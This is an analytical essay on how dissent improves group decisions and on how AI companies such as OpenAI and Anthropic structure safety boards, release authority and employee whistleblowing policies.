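| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had full information from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong, because people who disagreed had to explain themselves. Groups with a dissenter talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. They also returned to the information more often. As a result, more of C's hidden strengths came up. Members of one unanimous group told each other whom they preferred and chose that candidate without exchanging any facts.

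The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is fairly weak, since the difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The further benefit of having a member who was right is much clearer (p = 0.001). However, the experimenters couldn't assign these members entirely at random, because they needed people who already preferred C, and such people may also have been better at weighing evidence.

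These lone supporters of the best candidate did not have enough information to prove their case. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that if the majority always prevailed, a group in which two members shared a wrong favourite would never choose C. They argue that the proof emerged during the discussion, as the members combined what each of them knew.

The requirement for unanimity may have contributed to this. Two people who wanted to finish could not outvote the third, so they had to persuade her or keep talking. An objector on an advisory board has no such leverage, though a right to a fresh review would restore some of it.

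Earlier hidden-profile experiments were less encouraging. In 1985, Stasser and Titus expected conflict to help, but only 12% of their groups with conflicting information found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose information pointed the same way. This was a weak test, because Brodbeck and colleagues later calculated that the information had produced the intended pattern of opinions in at most 15 of the 57 groups. In their own 2002 experiment, only 5% of groups with a single dissenter succeeded. Of the groups in which all three members disagreed, 50% succeeded, but those groups always included someone who favoured the right answer.

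Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that one dissenter helped so little in the 2002 study because the best option had a smaller advantage, so groups had to share more information to notice it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. If it is right, a lone dissenter helps least when the evidence is finely balanced, as it may be in many disputes over a model's risk. A company could address this by including several people with different views on the board.

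An objector also needs a chance to argue. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive answer. The answer spread when people could discuss it, but spread less or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Giving the board only a count of the reviewers who object, or a manager's one-line summary, would leave out the argument, which is the part most likely to change anyone's mind. The researcher who ran the test should be able to present the argument and answer questions.

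Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that dissent can also prolong discussions and make groups less cohesive, and that members may withdraw from the task or from each other. They also stress that disagreement is worthless if nobody expresses it, and leaders have some influence over whether people speak up. They cite an experiment by Larson and colleagues in which the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option. Groups made better decisions when the leader invited participation than when the leader directed the discussion. An executive who opens a release review by announcing that the model looks ready probably makes it harder for the board to correct him.

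### From the laboratory to a safety board

Most of these participants were students, who had little to lose. Those who chose a pilot received nine euros for a session of about 100 minutes and, if their group was right, a chance of winning a music voucher. A researcher at an AI company may be risking a promotion or shares worth far more than her salary, and she will see the same colleagues the next morning. She has stronger reasons to stay silent, so conformity may be more common in a company than in the laboratory. On the other hand, she has professional expertise and may believe that lives depend on her answer, which could make her more willing to dissent. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that they studied strangers, and leave open whether dissent is easier or harder among friends.

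The groups also had no boss. Simulators in medicine and aviation allow a closer test. A senior doctor or captain follows a script that includes a dangerous mistake, and observers record whether the junior colleague objects. But the junior colleague knows it is an exercise, and the person she contradicts may have no say in her next appraisal.

In the pilot task, the experimenters promised that one candidate was clearly the best, which gave everyone a reason to keep looking. A safety board has no such promise, and its members may never learn who was right, because a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster will usually not cause one. After a year without a disaster, the executives who overruled the objector can sincerely believe that the outcome proves they were right.

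None of these experiments followed one dissenter through a series of decisions. A researcher who objects to four releases in a row may be right each time, but by the fourth her colleagues may think of her as the person who always objects. They may then listen to her the way Nemeth's participants listened to the devil's advocate.

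## Charters: safety boards and who can stop a model

Unlike the groups in those experiments, a safety board at an AI company has a chair, and the chief executive, who ranks above the chair, may not want to wait. The company's governing documents determine what happens when either of them disagrees with a board member.

OpenAI sets out most of these rules in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic divides them between its Responsible Scaling Policy and a corporate charter that lets an outside trust elect some of the directors.

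### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's safety board, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 framework, "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person they designate, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes final decisions for the group when needed.

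With terms this short, a chief executive who is tired of a member's objections can let her term expire and appoint someone else rather than dismiss her. OpenAI's anti-retaliation policy might cover her, but she would struggle to prove why she wasn't reappointed, since the framework doesn't require leadership to give a reason.

Staff must give the group two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests and any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and any notable limits to the information. The group can also ask for deeper testing or an outside expert's opinion. The four-page memo from the researcher in the earlier example would belong in the Capabilities Report only if whoever compiles that report considers her conclusion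 noteworthy.

The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks it to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

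There is a good reason for this rule. If the group could hold up a release by not finishing its review, any member able to stall the review would have an informal veto. However, the rule also stops members from delaying a decision while other people take a fresh look, which is the milder power that the theory supports.

Suppose the group has seven members, and two of them think a model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The chair sides with the other five and recommends release. OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require it to record that two members disagreed or why. The chief executive may therefore read a recommendation that looks unanimous. That could mislead him, because in the earlier three-reviewer example a model with one objection was more than ten times as likely to be unsafe as a model with none.

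Employees outside the group can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI limits what it shares about highly sensitive matters. The researcher could use the summary to check whether her finding had any effect, but the framework doesn't guarantee a reply to her argument.

The firmest rule applies to models with "Critical" capabilities, such as completing the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. Once the company accepts that a model has a Critical capability, an objector no longer has to argue that the risk justifies stopping. She still has to convince people that the model has that capability, and leadership has the final say on that too.

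OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders would learn from the announcement that OpenAI had relaxed a rule, but not whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group had objected.

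In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The company began rewriting its safety rules in August and has since described further reviews, before training and before internal use, that give researchers more chances to object. These reviews give researchers more influence over the decision only if someone other than the chief executive can act on their objections.

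### The directors' committee and the attorneys general

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee has a stronger power under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained in October 2025. OpenAI was then turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission alongside profit. The two states had a say because a charity controlled the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings listed the terms in a statement of no objection, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta secured safety commitments in a memorandum of understanding.

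Under the Delaware terms, the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see its information.

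These terms could help someone who objects to the thresholds themselves. If a researcher argues that OpenAI defines a dangerous model too narrowly, the leadership can reply that the model complies with the framework, but the committee can still stop the release. The terms are also harder to abandon than a framework the company can revise on its own, because OpenAI made the commitments to public officials and must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

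But the two boards can overlap heavily. The terms required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not also on the corporation's board, one of them the committee's chair. The other directors may sit on both boards and so oversee a corporation they help to run.

The committee also has to learn that a dispute exists. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lets its compliance team escalate a safety concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the committee "as appropriate". The employee can't insist that her objection go to the committee, even though it is the only one of the three that is independent of the chief executive.

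### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives responsibility for its safety framework to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) identified him as Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven co-founders. Employees who suspect that Anthropic has broken the framework report it to him. Reports about his own behaviour go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is another co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

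Under the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold and whether to release it. If they chose to proceed, they first had to share their decision, the capability report, and any internal or external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This protected the record of staff objections better than OpenAI's framework does, because critical comments were supposed to reach people outside management before the model went ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so an employee who objects in late 2026 can't rely on that wording.

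Kaplan is well placed to understand an objection because he is a scientist who helped build the company, but he also has a lot to lose from a delay. According to prospectus figures in Financial Express, he had about 242 million shares in September 2026, including some stock options, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offering price. The founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces his personal interest to perhaps $4 billion.

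### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's directors can pursue its mission of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people it affects, along with profit for stockholders. This permission is a weak safeguard because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges, the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap.

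In the original design, five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy oversee the company from outside. The trust chooses its own members, and it appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that trustees receive no shares but are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that they often attend board meetings. Trustees also advise the board and the leadership.

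The trust's main power is to elect directors. It elects four of the seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), published when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

The trust elects directors to three of those four seats by itself. It nominates the fourth director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Other stockholders elect the remaining three of the seven directors. These details come from Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly AI-edited rewrite of a news report, so they need some caution. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, also describes one of the seats as "trickier" than the others. Anthropic is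 a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement for independent directors to choose nominees.

If the three directors whom the trust elects alone want to hold back a model and the three whom stockholders elect want to release it, the seventh director decides. If he sides with the founders, the trust can't replace him without the nominating committee's consent. The founders can't install an ally on their own either, because the trust makes the nomination. So although the trust formally elects a majority of the board, it controls only three seats alone, one short of the four votes it would need to win a dispute.

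Even a secure majority would give the trust only indirect control over a release. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him or order him to stop, and a model might reach customers before they had finished. They could give advice sooner, but the leadership can reject it.

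### What the founders can do

The founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven founders decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder has one vote, so four of Dario Amodei's co-founders could outvote him. A founder with doubts about a model therefore has some formal leverage. But if only three founders want to replace a director, they lose, and they can't vote their three-sevenths of the share separately.

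Employees who aren't founders have a smaller role. Anthropic gives them a class of shares that carries votes on a few special matters, and the number of shares each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If the founders need employees' votes to do this, employees can also protect the trust by withholding those votes. This is an unusual power for staff, but an employee who has pledged nothing would have almost no part in it.

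The founders' control could last for decades. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it ends only 450 days after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. Five of the seven would have to leave first, and the process would then take about 18 months. After that, the special shares of both founders and employees disappear, and the trust's power to elect most of the board would matter much more.

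### How independent the trust has been

Before the prospectus appeared, outsiders could not easily tell whether the trust had filled its seats. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first thought this majority included Chris Liddell, who had joined in February, but later decided it more likely included Daniela Amodei. If so, the trust's majority depended on the company's own president. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, left less than six weeks after the announcement. By Kingston's count, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the stockholders.

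Kingston also worried that the three remaining trustees had more experience with foreign policy and economics than with the risk of people losing control of AI, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. thezvi similarly concludes from the prospectus that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training could still ask whether anyone disagreed and demand to hear from the dissenter. They would find it harder to judge her answer if the company's scientists told them she had misread the data.

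The trust had only three trustees because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who had joined the trust in January, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might later want an executive job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would offer it, and a waiting period between the two roles would reduce that incentive. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee.

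The listing will add financial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to delay a model for some time, but not to stop selling new ones. Its prospectus warns investors that it could delay or abandon opportunities because of its mission. thezvi thinks the document understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and also understates the danger. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when public benefit became costly.

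### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. The February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* named both councils, along with a compliance council at Google, among the bodies that could review and approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous capability threshold. A power to approve is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, but the framework did not specify which council would handle a particular case or whether Google's executives could overrule it.

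Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, left the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who would receive an assessment of the model and a recommendation. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, gave the decision to a leadership team after a review by research or product staff and, where needed, specialists from other fields. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made individual "risk owners" responsible for particular risks and described no standing safety board.

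Under these rules, an objector at Microsoft or Meta would appeal directly to executives, with no separate body to take her side. All four documents date from 2025, and newer versions may divide the power differently.

None of the companies' rules requires a safety board to record a dissenting member's opinion separately. The rules differ more in who chooses the decision-makers and who can overrule them.

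| Body | Who chooses its members | What it receives | Power over a release | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate, for one year | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends | Chief executive or delegate |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Reports it requires from leadership | Can halt it, under the 2025 terms | No executive |
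| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Reports on capabilities and on suspected breaches | Decided with the chief executive, under the May 2025 policy | The board |
| Anthropic: board of directors | Trust elects three, other stockholders three; the seventh needs the nominating committee's consent | The release decision and feedback on it, under the May 2025 policy | Can direct or dismiss the chief executive | Trust and stockholders, by changing directors |
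| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | The same decision and feedback, under the May 2025 policy | None directly; elects directors and advises | Founders and employees together, as thezvi reads the prospectus |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils | Not specified | Plans for models near a dangerous threshold | Could approve the plan, under the February 2025 framework | Not specified |
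| Microsoft: AI governance executives | The company | Assessment and recommendation | Decided, under the February 2025 framework | Not specified |
| Meta: leadership team | The company | Internal risk review | Decided, under the February 2025 framework | Not specified |
| xAI: individual risk owners | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Whether anyone has used these powers

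A charter can show that a committee has the power to halt a release, but not whether the committee has ever done so against the leadership's wishes. The power may have an effect even if it is never used. If OpenAI's executives expect the Safety and Security Committee to stop a model, they may fix or withdraw it before the committee meets, whereas they will go ahead if they expect the committee to approve everything. The committee overrules no one in either case, so outsiders can't tell the two apart.

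A body can also have a power it can't use in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but he was back within days. Anthropic's trust could face a similar problem if it elected directors in order to remove a popular founder. Employees and investors might threaten to leave, and the directors would have to judge whether a safer decision justified crippling the company.

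A rule also does not guarantee that managers will consult a board. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, which did not yet know about the test.

OpenAI could publish how often its leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and how often the directors' committee changes a decision, without revealing anything sensitive about a model. A number above zero would show that the bodies sometimes disagree. Zero could mean either that the leadership accepted every warning or that it appointed people who gave none.

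### Insiders and outsiders

The best argument for boards of insiders is that they understand the evidence. A senior researcher can read the transcripts of a test, notice that the testers gave the model too little time, and talk to them the same afternoon. A group that meets regularly and has access to confidential data can also use the fast track in OpenAI's framework for risks that develop quickly. Outside trustees would first need a briefing, probably from the executives whose decision they were supposed to check.

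Critics answer that insiders depend on the people they are supposed to check. At OpenAI, insiders owe their seats to the chief executive, and at Anthropic, the officer in charge has a stake in the company worth billions of dollars. Insiders may also share assumptions that make it hard for them to think of certain questions. Kreps describes echo chambers in Silicon Valley, where leaders sincerely believe that their work benefits humanity and may not ask how to measure that benefit. Even a sincere insider with no financial stake might therefore dismiss a valid objection.

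Insiders with large shareholdings have some incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since it would ruin the company, but that incentive is too weak. They can lose no more than the value of their shares, and everyone else bears the rest of the damage. Anthropic has reportedly warned in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Insiders might therefore accept a risk that isn't worth taking from the public's point of view.

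Anthropic's trustees are outsiders with no shares to protect, but they lack the technical expertise to assess an objection by themselves, and they can't stop a model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

A company could have a group of insiders review each model and send any member's written dissent, unedited, to an independent body that can delay the release. OpenAI already has a Safety Advisory Group with the knowledge to review models and a directors' committee with the power to halt a release. It would only need to add a rule that the committee must receive any group member's dissent before leadership makes its final decision.

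The rule would create extra work for the committee. With the earlier example's three reviewers and one unsafe model in twenty, at least one reviewer would object to about 30% of all models (0.95 × 27.1% + 0.05 × 93.6%). More reviewers would raise more objections. The committee would need some technical staff of its own to assess the objections, because otherwise it would have to ask the leadership whether the dissenter was right.

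## Company policies: how employees raise a safety concern

A safety board can consider only the objections that reach it, and most employees don't sit on one. An employee whose manager dismisses her concern needs another way to raise it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that describes one. Suppose the researcher with the four-page memo about the virus works at OpenAI, and her manager has told her that the threshold question is settled.

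### One concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 gives employees wide scope to object. Its examples of safety concerns include weak safeguards, gaps in testing or launch processes, and new risks from a model's capabilities. Employees need only a reasonable belief that a concern requires more attention. The company would prefer them to try ordinary discussion first, but they can go to the compliance team at any time. Managers must pass issues on promptly, though this doesn't much help an employee whose manager thinks there is no issue.

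An OpenAI employee can write to the compliance team under their own name or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The compliance team also manages the line and can exchange messages there with an employee without learning their name. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify the employee. These measures may not protect a safety researcher whose identity is clear from the details of the report. For example, if five people ran a safety test and only one argued with the manager about the threshold, the manager could tell who had reported the disagreement. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but in the 2026 version the company promises only to respect requests for anonymity.

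The compliance team tracks her concern and reviews it with subject-matter experts. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't specify whether these experts are internal or external. If they are internal, the manager who rejected her memo could be one of them. He is probably among the employees who know most about virus tests, and the policy doesn't exclude him.

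OpenAI's reviewers then ask only whether the right people decided on "sufficient information". If they find that the safety board received only the manager's one-line summary, they have good reason to send the memo to the board. If the board read the memo and rejected it, the reviewers can conclude that the company made a "business or policy decision" with the appropriate people involved, and stop without asking whether the model would help a novice grow the virus.

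The word "sufficient" gives reviewers some discretion. A reviewer could escalate the concern on the grounds that the board should not have rejected the memo without a second test of the model. But OpenAI doesn't define the word, so a cautious compliance officer and an accommodating one might treat the same memo differently.

Even this limited review improves on the 2024 policy, under which OpenAI referred concerns about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them. Her objection could have gone back to the people planning the release. Now someone outside that team has to review how it made the decision.

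OpenAI doesn't promise to delay a release while it reviews a concern, and it sets no deadline for finishing the review. If an employee reports a concern ten days before a launch, the public may be using the model before she gets an answer. When the review is over, the compliance team will tell her so and share as much about the outcome as it considers appropriate. OpenAI warns that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so not every concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction".

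### Stricter rules for misconduct

If she had accused her manager of fraud, she would have received a faster and more thorough response.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with sufficient information? |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before assigning the case | Not mentioned |
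| Method | Documents and interviews | Review with subject-matter experts |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | No deadline |
| Follow-up | Possible contact 30–45 days after closure, for retaliation and some other cases | Not mentioned |

AIWI counts these deadlines among the major improvements in the 2026 policy. They are a major improvement for someone who reports harassment, but OpenAI applies them only to the misconduct procedure.

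The same event can count as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Suppose a team releases a model without running a required test. To get an investigation, a researcher would have to allege that her colleagues skipped the test on purpose, which she probably can't know. She could report it as both, but accusing colleagues of deliberate misconduct is a poor way to raise a scientific disagreement with them.

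Retaliation also counts as misconduct, so if her manager demotes her over the memo, she can ask for an investigation of the demotion, with documents and interviews. She couldn't get an investigation of this kind into the virus.

OpenAI has reasons to handle scientific disagreements more gently. A formal investigation would put an employee's colleagues under suspicion for an honest judgement, and fear of that may discourage people from making close calls or writing down their doubts. Compliance staff are also better placed to find out who saw a memo than to decide whether it was right. These are good reasons not to treat a disagreement as an offence, but they don't explain why a safety concern should have no deadline or why its reviewers shouldn't have to declare conflicts of interest.

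### Talking to outside evaluators

The researcher might prefer to show her results to an outside evaluator, but the policy gives her little help. OpenAI lists mishandling restricted data, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It protects reports to public authorities, but not to evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which are private organisations. It also promises to protect good-faith "internal discussion", which doesn't obviously include a call with METR. In the European Union, telling a civil society organisation may count as a public disclosure, which the law protects only in limited circumstances.

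Whether an employee may talk to an evaluator therefore depends on what OpenAI has authorised her to share. When the company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, replied that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. Both statements could be true, because someone whose job is to talk to METR can still share a document without permission. OpenAI's first statement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, referred to "established company procedures". The Raising Concerns Policy doesn't set out those procedures or define restricted data, so outsiders can't check how clear the rules were.

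OpenAI has since written down some limits for the assessors it agreed to embed in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an employee who contacts Apollo's assessors without prior approval can't have a substantive conversation with them until OpenAI is involved. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet approved, but the request has to come from the assessor, so a worried researcher without approval can't start a confidential conversation herself. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

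A company has a legitimate interest in knowing which secrets its employees share with outsiders. That interest is weaker when the outsider is an embedded assessor rather than a journalist, because the assessors already work with unreleased models and OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports. OpenAI could let any employee raise a safety concern with an embedded assessor in confidence and make the assessor responsible for keeping trade secrets out of the published findings. Some information might still leak. But under the present arrangement, management learns that an employee wants to talk before she has said anything of substance, and many employees would probably not bother.

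### Anthropic's narrower policy

Outside evaluators may have a clearer way to raise safety concerns at Anthropic. In December 2025, the company published a policy on noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy and on retaliation against people who report it. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks research partners and evaluation organisations can use the reporting channel too. AIWI planned to ask Anthropic which ones the policy covers.

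Anthropic employees can report a safety concern anonymously through NAVEX, an external reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared the decision on releases under the May 2025 rules. A report would therefore reach someone with authority to act on it, whereas OpenAI's compliance team can only pass a concern on.

The disadvantage is that he may have to judge his own decision. If a complaint about a release went to the president instead, she would be judging a decision her brother had helped make. A complaint about a release may also not count as a complaint about the officer's behaviour, in which case it would go to him.

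The researcher with the virus memo might not be able to use this policy, because she disputes her colleagues' judgement, not whether they followed the procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has sections on a roadmap for safety work and on Risk Reports, including their contents and external review. She could report a Risk Report that left out something Anthropic's rules required, but she would have a much harder time objecting under the policy to one that described her results accurately and then reached a conclusion she considered reckless.

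Anthropic may have a broader reporting channel than its published policy describes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, asked developers about their reporting rules in a company survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic answered that its policy covered credible safety concerns even if no specific rule had been broken, as well as pressure to suppress concerns and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators. It had not published any policy at that point, and the one it released the following month is narrower. Anthropic says that other, unpublished policies deal with other violations. If one of those covers the researcher's disagreement, she may be better protected than the published text suggests.

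Anthropic also promised to check whether its policy works, through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI calls this the first such public commitment by a leading AI company. Anthropic does not say what it will measure or promise to publish the results.

### What the assessments found

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with the help of whistleblowing scholars, an employment lawyer and others, and sent the company 13 recommendations. Its preliminary assessment of the 2026 version found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the larger role for the compliance team, because many reports had previously gone to OpenAI's legal team, whose main duty is to protect the company. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not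 have caused the changes.

The remaining gaps AIWI found include the lack of an appeal route and of any way for an employee to take a disputed outcome directly to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI also found little detail on how independent the compliance team is from lawyers, human resources and executives. Only in its European Union appendix does OpenAI promise to ask for consent before revealing the identity of someone who reports a concern. The company also does not rule out invoking attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, over its discussions of a report. If the researcher later sued for retaliation, OpenAI might withhold messages showing what its reviewers thought of her memo.

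AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. This assessment is more persuasive than it would be from OpenAI, because AIWI's founder, Koch, is critical of the industry. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the dismissals at OpenAI exposed the risks of self-policing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) compared more companies, scoring them out of ten. The scores date from November 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own.

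| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight of the reporting system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies scored well for letting people report concerns and forbidding managers to punish them, but poorly for how they handle reports. All eight companies in the analysis, which also included three Chinese developers, scored zero for both a right to appeal and rules on how long to keep reports. Only Meta received any points, five, for a secure documentation system with an audit trail. OpenAI's 2026 policy would probably raise its investigation score, but mostly for reports of misconduct.

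Even the rules against retaliation are incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all answered the survey's question about these rules, and none said its policy specified remedies such as reinstatement or compensation. A researcher who proves that her manager retaliated against her can therefore expect him to be disciplined, but doesn't know whether she will get her old role back.

Contracts may also discourage an employee from speaking publicly. In the same survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but not internal reports or reports to regulators. It also said that it no longer used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person to criticise the company, except where both sides had agreed to one in a specific case. Anthropic said that its agreements contained no clauses that could deter people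 from disclosing safety concerns.

Some of the survey answers are hard to reconcile with the companies' published rules. The institute asked whether each policy protected people who went to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil society groups when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but the only passage it quoted in support was about government agencies, and its policy at the time didn't mention journalists. The institute still gave OpenAI ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, which seems too generous.

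Google DeepMind reported that it acknowledged concerns within seven days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90, and that employees could escalate internally and to regulators if it missed a deadline. These would be the strongest deadlines of any company in the survey. But the institute gave Google zero for the first deadline and two for feedback within three months, perhaps because it couldn't find the promises in a public document.

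### The campaign for publication

AIWI has tried to make such checks possible with its Publish Your Policies campaign, which it launched in July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. At the time, five of the six companies it was tracking had published no policy, according to *Call on AI Companies*. More than 35 signatories joined, including academics, legal experts and former employees of AI companies.

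AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. A company at Level 0 discloses little more than a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate. At Level 1, it publishes the full policy, including who may report, how investigations work, and whether employees can appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many people left the company after making a report. AIWI asks companies to reach at least Level 1.

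AIWI argues that companies would lose nothing by publishing their rules for handling complaints, because the rules contain no trade secrets. It cites companies in other industries that publish theirs, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI acknowledges that publication can't show that a company follows its rules. Publication does let employees and lawyers find gaps in a policy before anyone has to rely on it. For example, the lack of a deadline for safety concerns in OpenAI's policy is visible only because OpenAI published the text.

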